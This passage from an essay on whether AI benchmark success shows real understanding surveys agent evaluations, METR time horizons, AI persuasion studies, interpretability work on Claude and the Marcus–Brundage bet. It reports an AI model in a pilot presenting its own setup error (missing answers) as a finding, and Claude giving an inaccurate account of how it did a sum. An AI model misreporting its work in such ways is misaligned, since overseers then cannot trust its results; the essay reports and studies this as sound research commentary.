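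These projects are tasks by the definition used here, even though they lack a score, because the brief fixes the goal and the limits in advance. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the jobs in this and two other benchmarks of paid work are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that a machine could replace the people who do them. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear.

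The low rates may be due as much to the length and variety of the projects as to the lack of a score. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of professional tasks with checkable outcomes, the best model passed 45.9%. That is nearly three times Fable 5's rate on freelance projects, which fits the task reading, but the models and tasks are different. The best model also failed more than half of the tasks even though they have a score.

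### Research questions

In a freelance project, the client has already decided what to make, but researchers have to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this kind of work. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't have found the answers online. The agent tried to answer each paper's central question. The result was then reviewed by one or two of the people who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question.

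One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from what it was prepared for. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days for each, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on its own computation, plus separate credits for running experiments.

It did all the engineering without help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

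The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent's first ideas resembled their own early ones, but it dropped each idea after a small test, often on artificial or hand-picked data. In the run on tables, it discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had looked for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

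The agent had access to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. If the agent had lacked only a verdict on its work, as the simplest version of the task reading implies, these reviews should have helped. Instead, it added caveats and narrowed its claims, and it ended both runs with more than half of its computing budget unused.

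Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could one day be used as a training reward, because these models seem better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. They say this is unproven. Both of the reviewed papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

A second run on the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced many of the same mistakes, though this model spent its whole budget in just over two days. The evidence is still thin because there were only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that a machine had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No human researcher attempted either question in six days, so we don't know what a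 good researcher would have produced. The deadline is unlikely to explain everything, though, because some of the money for the earlier work was left unspent.

Newer models have similar trouble with judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the kind of work Epoch AI staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items in rubrics based on the standards for human staff. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as data analysis, than on work that required judgement.

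In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' replies so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. A careful student might also set the limit too low, but should notice the mistake on seeing the results.

Although the models averaged 65%, Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every result, so the average is not the share of tasks the models finished. However, they had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once a machine can do them keeps the average low, so anyone who tracks it over time should also count the tasks that have been removed.

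### Longer and messier tasks

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability is the time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the probability of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

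These estimates became unreliable in 2026 because models were completing nearly all of the tasks. Finding where the fitted curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes. With few failures, the estimate depends mostly on a handful of very long tasks and the assumptions behind the curve. In March, a correction to the modelling lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

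In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR examined whether the rising horizon reflected progress only on tidy tasks. It rated its tasks for messiness, such as whether the situation could change while the model worked or whether mistakes could be irreversible. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests that their progress isn't limited to tidy tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they can improve without a score, because most of METR's messy tasks were also scored automatically.

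The time horizon also doesn't transfer to other kinds of work. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its freelance projects by how long they took a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a trained person, but they took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours. A model's ability to do "16-hour tasks" in software is therefore weak evidence that it can do a 16-hour task in another field.

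### Persuasion and literary preference

Nobody can write down the steps for changing a stranger's mind, and persuasion once seemed an unlikely skill for a machine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations in the first experiment lasted about 14 minutes.

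The table gives the average change in percentage points, beyond the change after a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

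The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

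Most of the advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

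These experiments would be evidence against a gap only if persuasion were unscored, but here researchers scored it by the change in ratings on a 100-point scale. They can collect this measure within the hour and repeat it thousands of times. Earlier studies had already compared strategies for shifting such ratings, and the AI's instructions came from those studies. Persuasion in this form meets four of the five criteria for specifiable work, because success is agreed, checking is easy, the goal is given and the horizon is short, but it doesn't meet the fifth because the set of moves is open.

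So the result fits the task reading without stretching its terms, if we accept that a score can come from people's reactions as well as from a rulebook or a program. Many human skills aim to produce a reaction.

But the score covers only part of what we might want from a persuader. It leaves out whether people were right to change their minds and whether the change lasts after the conversation ends. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

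*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate coaches preferred the system's arguments, evidence and cases to human ones. This result comes from the system's own developers, and competitive debate already has judges, fixed speeches and a winner.

Literary writing raises the same problem about what counts as a score. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked several language models and writers with graduate training to produce passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples in the prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained a model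 on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages.

The reversal came from adding a stock of examples, which is one of the three ways of specifying a task. The researchers had also chosen the author, the length and the content, so the writers and the models already knew what to write. A novelist has to work that out, and a preference between two short passages doesn't show whether a book will still seem worth reading after 300 pages. Readers could judge that too, but each judgment would take days.

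### Other explanations for the gap

Even where a gap exists, it may come from a lack of context rather than the missing score. Maintainers know why their project avoids a certain library, and a new employee learns such things by asking. The audits of the coding benchmarks show that much of this knowledge never gets into the written task descriptions. A model that can't ask for it may fail at a well-defined task, as a competent stranger would.

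Memory is another, and it made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI acknowledges that when software summarises older material during a long job, each summary can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed. It introduced an experimental feature with Astra that keeps notes and lets the model search its earlier work. Poor memory could explain why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied forgot instructions about page limits and how long to explore. It explains the agents' bad experiments less convincingly, because a software fault wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and five times in the other, yet both papers were poor in similar ways.

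The remaining explanations concern people. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar programmers. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The output of finished software rose much less. MIT Sloan reports increases of 50% in projects and 30% in releases.

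Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking figures to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can hardly replace the other. Slow adoption can't explain the decline, because the figures describe people who had already adopted the tools.

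In a simple production formula that weights AI effort A and human effort H equally, that elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If A and H both start at 1, doubling A while H stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%.

The bottleneck explanation and the task reading partly overlap. People review code because tests miss some things that matter, as METR's maintainers found. If there were a trustworthy score for a finished product, companies could let a program do the reviewing. But people also keep a step for themselves out of habit or because someone has to be legally responsible, and those reasons don't depend on what a machine can do.

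Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four major marketplaces but no rise in total app use. The lack of a rise is weak evidence about what the machines can do, because people have limited time for apps, however good the apps are.

### What would show the gap closing

Repeating METR's comparison with current models would give the clearest sign. If maintainers accepted a model's test-passing patches about as often as they accepted the human ones, 68% of the time, the gap would have closed for small repairs. The model should be able to ask questions and revise its patch, as a human contributor can, so that a lack of context doesn't explain any remaining gap.

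For larger work, scores on the Remote Labor Index would have to rise well beyond 15.8% with human evaluators and an unchanged setup, so that people could credit the increase to the models. For research, people who wrote unpublished papers would have to recommend accepting machine-written answers. They should review those answers blind, mixed with papers by people who had the same question and the same six days.

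None of these results would separate the two readings if developers had first built a score for that kind of work. A company could collect thousands of freelance briefs, write a rubric for each and train a model on them until human evaluators were satisfied. The task reading would explain that success the same way it explains success at chess. Success would be much harder to explain that way if developers had neither a rubric nor a large stock of finished examples for that kind of work. To test this, researchers would need to know what the model had trained on, which companies currently do not disclose.

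## Does it matter how the machine produces the answer?

Even if we knew what a model was trained on, we still wouldn't know how it arrives at an answer. A child who says 7 × 8 is 56 may have memorised the table or added up seven eights. We can't tell from the answer, though we might find out by asking for 7 × 18. The arguments for both the task reading and the goalpost reading have so far relied mainly on what machines achieve. Ned Block and John Searle argued decades ago that achievements alone can't show whether a machine understands.

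### The look-up table

In 1981 Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that would fit in that time. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly what the two have typed so far and sends the next line. Every reply makes sense because a person approved it in advance. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

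If he is right, producing sensible replies can't be all there is to intelligence. But his example doesn't show that any real machine works like this, or that sensible replies are poor evidence of intelligence.

The usual answer is that no such table could exist. Suppose that only five words would make sense at each point in a 200-word conversation. There would then be 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, sensible conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In the 2026 discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin accepts this but calls it irrelevant. He says the table shows that an unintelligent system could give the right replies, which leaves open how large such a system has to be. He cites language models as proof that it can be much smaller than the universe.

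That last remark assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Size also matters more than Maudlin allows. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't store replies to 10¹⁴⁰ conversations, so it must work most of them out from something far more compact, though it might still do so with a large collection of shallow rules of thumb. A fixed exam is different, because a small version of Block's machine, a table with a few thousand entries, could pass one if the questions had leaked. Critics have this possibility in mind when they worry that a model has memorised a benchmark.

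### The Chinese room

In Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room answers Chinese questions using a rulebook that tells him, in English, which shapes to write in response to the shapes he receives. The experiment doesn't depend on stored answers. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

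The best-known objection is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the shapes meant. Defenders answer that his head would then contain two separate sets of abilities, and that when he says in English that he doesn't understand the shapes, he is speaking for only one of them.

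I don't think intuition can settle this, because a real person would need many lifetimes to follow the rules for a single reply, and nobody knows what it would be like to have memorised them. The example shows that whatever carries out the steps needn't understand them, but not that the whole system lacks understanding.

Block's argument gives us a reason to look inside a machine, since one that works out its answers may deserve credit that the table doesn't. Searle's argument doesn't, because his rulebook could contain any program, including one with a detailed model of the world, and he would draw the same conclusion. The experiments that follow therefore can't change the mind of anyone who accepts his argument, but they should matter to most other people.

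### A board inside an Othello program

Othello is a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules, and it learned to propose legal moves. They then trained a probe, a small program that predicts the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model. When the researchers changed the internal numbers to represent a different board, the model proposed moves that were legal on that board. So the model was using this information about the board to choose its moves.

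In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model can use the board for anything else. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so a model that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label. On a scale where 1 means the labels always match, a model of the type used for language scored 0.70 after learning Othello, and one that had not been trained on any games before the test scored 0.71.

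They also trained a model to report the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the board it reported frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with what Li's group found. A model trained only to make legal moves may track mainly the features of the board that determine which moves are legal.

### Planning and arithmetic in Claude

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a study of their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with components easier to interpret, traced which of these influenced the answer, and suppressed some of them to check. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and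 worked out the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95.

When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That answer came from what people write about addition and did not match the method the researchers had traced. The researchers also reported that tracing gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are among the clearest.

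*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used a simpler method on later Claude models. A language model calculates in stages, called layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as lists of numbers. A small change to one of these lists, h, produces a small change in the lists at the final layer, from which the model predicts words. The researchers measured this effect, averaged it over a thousand texts, and wrote the result as a matrix, J. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into word scores ranks the words that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. Because of the averaging, the ranking can include words that the model could say but isn't about to.

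One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" ranked high at the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, the same kind of swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate step 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

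The pattern for "spider" might already have contained the answer "8", in which case the swap would not be evidence of intermediate steps. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer directly. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. In another example, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the ranking showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. Looking up a stored answer of 49 would not require computing 21 or 42.

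Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports a test of whether one pattern serves several purposes. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, all four answers changed to the correct ones for China. The swap was less reliable across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, where it worked 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because Claude handles small numbers in some other way or because the method fails to detect them.

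Much of what Claude does doesn't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns throughout, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

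This is better evidence that a model works out some answers than a high score is, but Anthropic was studying its own product. Two outside neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), questioned the researchers before publication and say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing then, partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. The method is also limited to concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and finding "spider" between a web and eight legs is much simpler than explaining how a model proves a theorem.

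### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues chose orbits for their main experiment because the history of astronomy offers a comparison. Johannes Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the shape with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides.

The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers ran the search on five sets of solar systems and found five different laws, all wrong. In one,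 the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

If that is how predictive success usually works, a model could do extremely well at one task and learn nothing it can apply to the next. But the result may depend on how the researchers set up the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so badly. Liu's group gave a similar network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network received and used probes to look for two kinds of information. The table gives the R² for each.

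| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented the ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, and the force when it was given only two. This result undermines any claim that networks of this type can't arrive at Newton's law, though people had to impose the two-position limit. The network with the long history also made more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method. A probe shows only that information is present. Vafa's test was harder because it required the network to use the information for a new purpose.

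### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for gaps of this kind without examining the models' internal workings. They argue that an exam can test a person with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question exposes the mistake. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may answer all the well-chosen questions correctly and still not understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

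"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this last failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

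In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly classified that word as not rhyming. A model that learns from text has no access to the sound of words, so this failure may be weak evidence about its grasp of the concept, but the lack of sound doesn't explain the mistakes in game theory.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. When the researchers showed each model an example it had written and asked whether it really was an example, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini under 2%. But on a broader test, in which models graded their own answers to new questions, o3-mini gave the wrong grade about a third of the time.

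In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that agree with experts do so for the same reasons. They had six models rate the reliability and political leaning of 2,302 news outlets and compared the ratings with those of professional agencies. They also had people evaluate outlets by the same procedure. The models often agreed with the experts, but the models' explanations drew more on words associated with reliable or unreliable outlets, while the human raters drew more on editorial standards and what they knew about the subject.

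A *Scientific American* account of a similar test says that models' reasons "bear no resemblance to human reasoning". The published summary of the Loru study, reprinted in MindBlog's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025), more cautiously says that the models "may rely on" associations between words. That caution is justified, because a model's stated reasons, such as Claude's claim that it had carried the one, are weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

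### Would people pass the same inspection?

People's stated reasons aren't reliable either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and nobody mentioned position. If models fail a test because their explanations don't match what they did, these shoppers would fail it too.

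Kepler predicted orbits extremely well but had no correct law of force, so he would have failed Vafa's test. Yet we still think he understood something about the planets, though less than Newton did. Perhaps something similar is true of a network that represents ellipses.

People also give correct definitions and then misapply them. Around 1990 the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur gave his students a test of basic ideas about force. They could all recite Newton's third law, by which two colliding objects push on each other equally hard. Many still answered that a heavy lorry pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes back. One student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught her or the way she really thought about such things. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a person who answers the right questions correctly must have the concept, but Mazur's students had been passing conventional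 exams.

Even so, the human mistakes were more consistent. Most of the students who got the lorry wrong made the same mistake, and a teacher who knows about it can write a question to catch it. Kepler was wrong about force in one consistent way, whereas the network gave a different formula for each sample. If models' mistakes have no pattern, the examiner doesn't know what to ask next. Mancoridis and colleagues checked only informally that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, so they haven't measured how large the difference between people and models is. A proper comparison would give the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly.

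### The case for looking past the score

Melanie Mitchell, who argues that tests written for people carry hidden assumptions, gives an example in The Yale Review of a machine getting the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers reported on a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors had more often put a ruler next to malignant lesions. Its accuracy on those photographs would have misled any doctor who took pictures without a ruler.

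Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, who can't be questioned directly. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and uses the story of Clever Hans as a warning. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. He began to fail when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask him questions they didn't know the answers to. Hans had been watching for tiny movements people made when he reached the right number of taps.

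Pfungst used control experiments to find the mechanism without looking inside the horse. Such an experiment changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the answers change. Mitchell describes one for language models, in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, whatever their size. All the models in the study did substantially worse when such details were added. Those models are now old, but the same method can test new ones.

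In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that behaviour is limited evidence of intelligence, and that test scores become less informative when companies chase them, as Goodhart's law predicts. He wants researchers to uncover the mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

Mitchell's approach and Millière's complement each other. Researchers can run control experiments on any model they can query, whereas tracing requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies often don't release. But someone has to think of each control, and nobody would have tested photographs without rulers until they suspected that the rulers mattered. Tracing can suggest what to test for. It can also miss things, so a model may be using a trick even if tracing finds no sign of it.

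### What would count as understanding?

A standard that fits these experiments would have three conditions. The machine must work from an internal representation of whatever the question is about. Changing that representation must change the answers as changing the real thing would. And the machine must be able to use the representation for questions unlike those it was trained on.

Block's table fails at once because its entries stand only for whole conversations. Li's Othello model meets the first two conditions for legal moves, but Vafa's results suggest that such models fail the third. Claude meets the first two for spiders and France, but much less reliably for numbers. Anthropic's swaps don't test the third condition well because Claude must have read about the capital of China many times. People meet all three for subjects they know well, but often not for subjects they have crammed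 for an exam.

Evidence about how a machine produces its answers would bear on the dispute over the milestones. The task reading assumes that a machine without understanding was about as likely to reach them as a machine with it. Researchers would support that assumption if they traced a model's bar exam answers and found mostly tricks like the ruler. The assumption would look much weaker if they found that the model represents contracts and their parties and uses the same representations to advise a client on a new kind of deal.

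But the parties haven't agreed on this standard or any other. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes three kinds of criteria that people use to judge understanding: competent behaviour, the organisation of a system's internal states, and whether those states connect to the world through perception and action. Chen and his colleagues come close to judging by behaviour. In a passage quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, they say that having a world model takes only the ability to predict "what would happen if circumstances differed". That definition doesn't require examining a system's internal states. People who insist on perception and action would want to know whether Claude has ever seen a spider. According to Searle, no finding about a program could be enough to show that it understands.

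Maudlin does care about the mechanism. He thinks we should call a system intelligent if it produces its answers in ways "appropriately similar" to ours, but he also says we don't know how we produce ours. Until neuroscientists can trace how a person works out that an animal that spins webs has eight legs, nobody can say whether Claude's method, which includes "spider" as an intermediate step, is similar enough.

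## What does each reading predict, and how have the predictions fared?

People who hold the two readings should expect different things from the next few years, and anyone can check what happens, even if nobody can say whether a machine's method is similar enough to ours.

On the task reading, machines became good at Go and olympiad mathematics because developers could train them against a test. Machines should therefore master fields roughly in order of how easily people can check success, and they should do better on scored work than on unscored work until somebody finds a way to score it. A machine that has learned a task without learning the underlying subject should do worse when someone changes the task slightly. Choosing goals should remain a human job the longest, because developers need a goal before they can build a test.

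The weaker version of the goalpost reading holds that critics have a poor record of naming requirements, and it predicts only that machines will meet the next one they name too. People who add that machines already understand should also expect unscored work to improve as fast as scored work, even without new scoring, and general systems to learn fields nobody trained them for.

| Reading | Prediction | What would count against it |
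|---|---|---|
| Task | Fields fall in order of how cheaply people can check success | Machines master a field that is hard to check before one that is easy to check |
| Task | Scores run ahead of unscored work until someone builds a score | Experts accept unscored work just as often, though nobody trained the machine on rubrics for it |
| Task | Small changes to a task cost performance | Results hold steady on altered versions the developers never saw |
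| Task | Choosing goals stays human longest | Specialists value machine-chosen problems while machines still fail at many problems people set |
| Goalpost | Unscored work improves at the same pace without new scoring | Unscored work stalls until someone builds a score for it |
| Goalpost | General systems pick up fields they weren't trained for | Systems stay at a beginner's level until developers train them in the field |
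| Goalpost | Each new criterion falls in its turn | A criterion survives many years of serious attempts |

The prediction about order fits the past badly. GPT-3 wrote passable prose in 2020, although only a reader can judge prose. Competition mathematics, where a program can check answers against a key, still looked hard enough in 2022 for two forecasters to bet against it. Defenders can reply that models had a vast stock of human prose to learn from. But then the prediction covers only fields without such a stock, which makes it weaker.

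### Marcus's five tasks and the bet on ten

Written forecasts are a better check, because others can see whether they were changed later. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* with five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel that go beyond its literal text, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and turn any published proof into a form that a program can check. He offered to bet $100,000 that machines would manage no more than two.

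In June 2024, two years after proposing the bet, he added that a single system had to manage three of the five tasks. This made the bet harder for him to lose, and it could be seen as changing the standard after the fact. But he dated the addition, and he had already written that one or two successes would not amount to general intelligence. The addition rules out only a collection of separate programs, so he would still lose if one language model did three of the five.

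At the end of 2024 Marcus made a bet on a longer list with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, four of them from the 2022 list. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on robot hardware. If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

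Judges whom both men accept will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Using ten completely separate systems won't count. The judges will rule after the deadline, so the last column below gives the evidence so far.

| Task, shortened | How people would check it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Questions, marked by people who have seen it | Open |
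| Follow a new novel in the same way | Questions, marked by readers | Open |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Fact-checking, then an editor's judgement | Open |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | The game's own result | Strong, from ARC-AGI-3 and Pokémon |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Looking up the cases, then a lawyer's judgement | Open |
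| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Tests, which can miss bugs | Mixed: older models' patches often passed tests but fell short of maintainers' standards |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books almost unaided | Expert readers | Thin: readers have preferred machine prose, but only in short passages |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Expert readers | Open |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Specialists, often over years | Disputed: people chose the most famous problems |
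| Turn published proofs into checkable form | A proof assistant | Strong, though the agreed trial requires 20 papers out of 20 |

At the end of 2025 Marcus thought that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none. The strongest evidence since then concerns learning games and translating proofs, the two tasks that a program can mark. The task reading implies this order, but evidence also arrives first where measuring is easy. Testing whether a machine can follow a new film requires finding a film it can't have read about, writing questions and recruiting viewers for comparison, so an "open" row doesn't mean that machines have been tested and failed.

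A win for Marcus could also mean less than it seems to. Even if machines could do all seven of the other tasks, Brundage would still need one to produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but Brundage would lose the bet if a machine managed exactly seven, although that machine could do more than most people can.

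On the Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The page also showed a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus proposed would happen before 2030. Metaculus forecasters therefore mostly expected AI to accomplish his tasks, but too late for Brundage to win the bet.

### Brooks's scorecard

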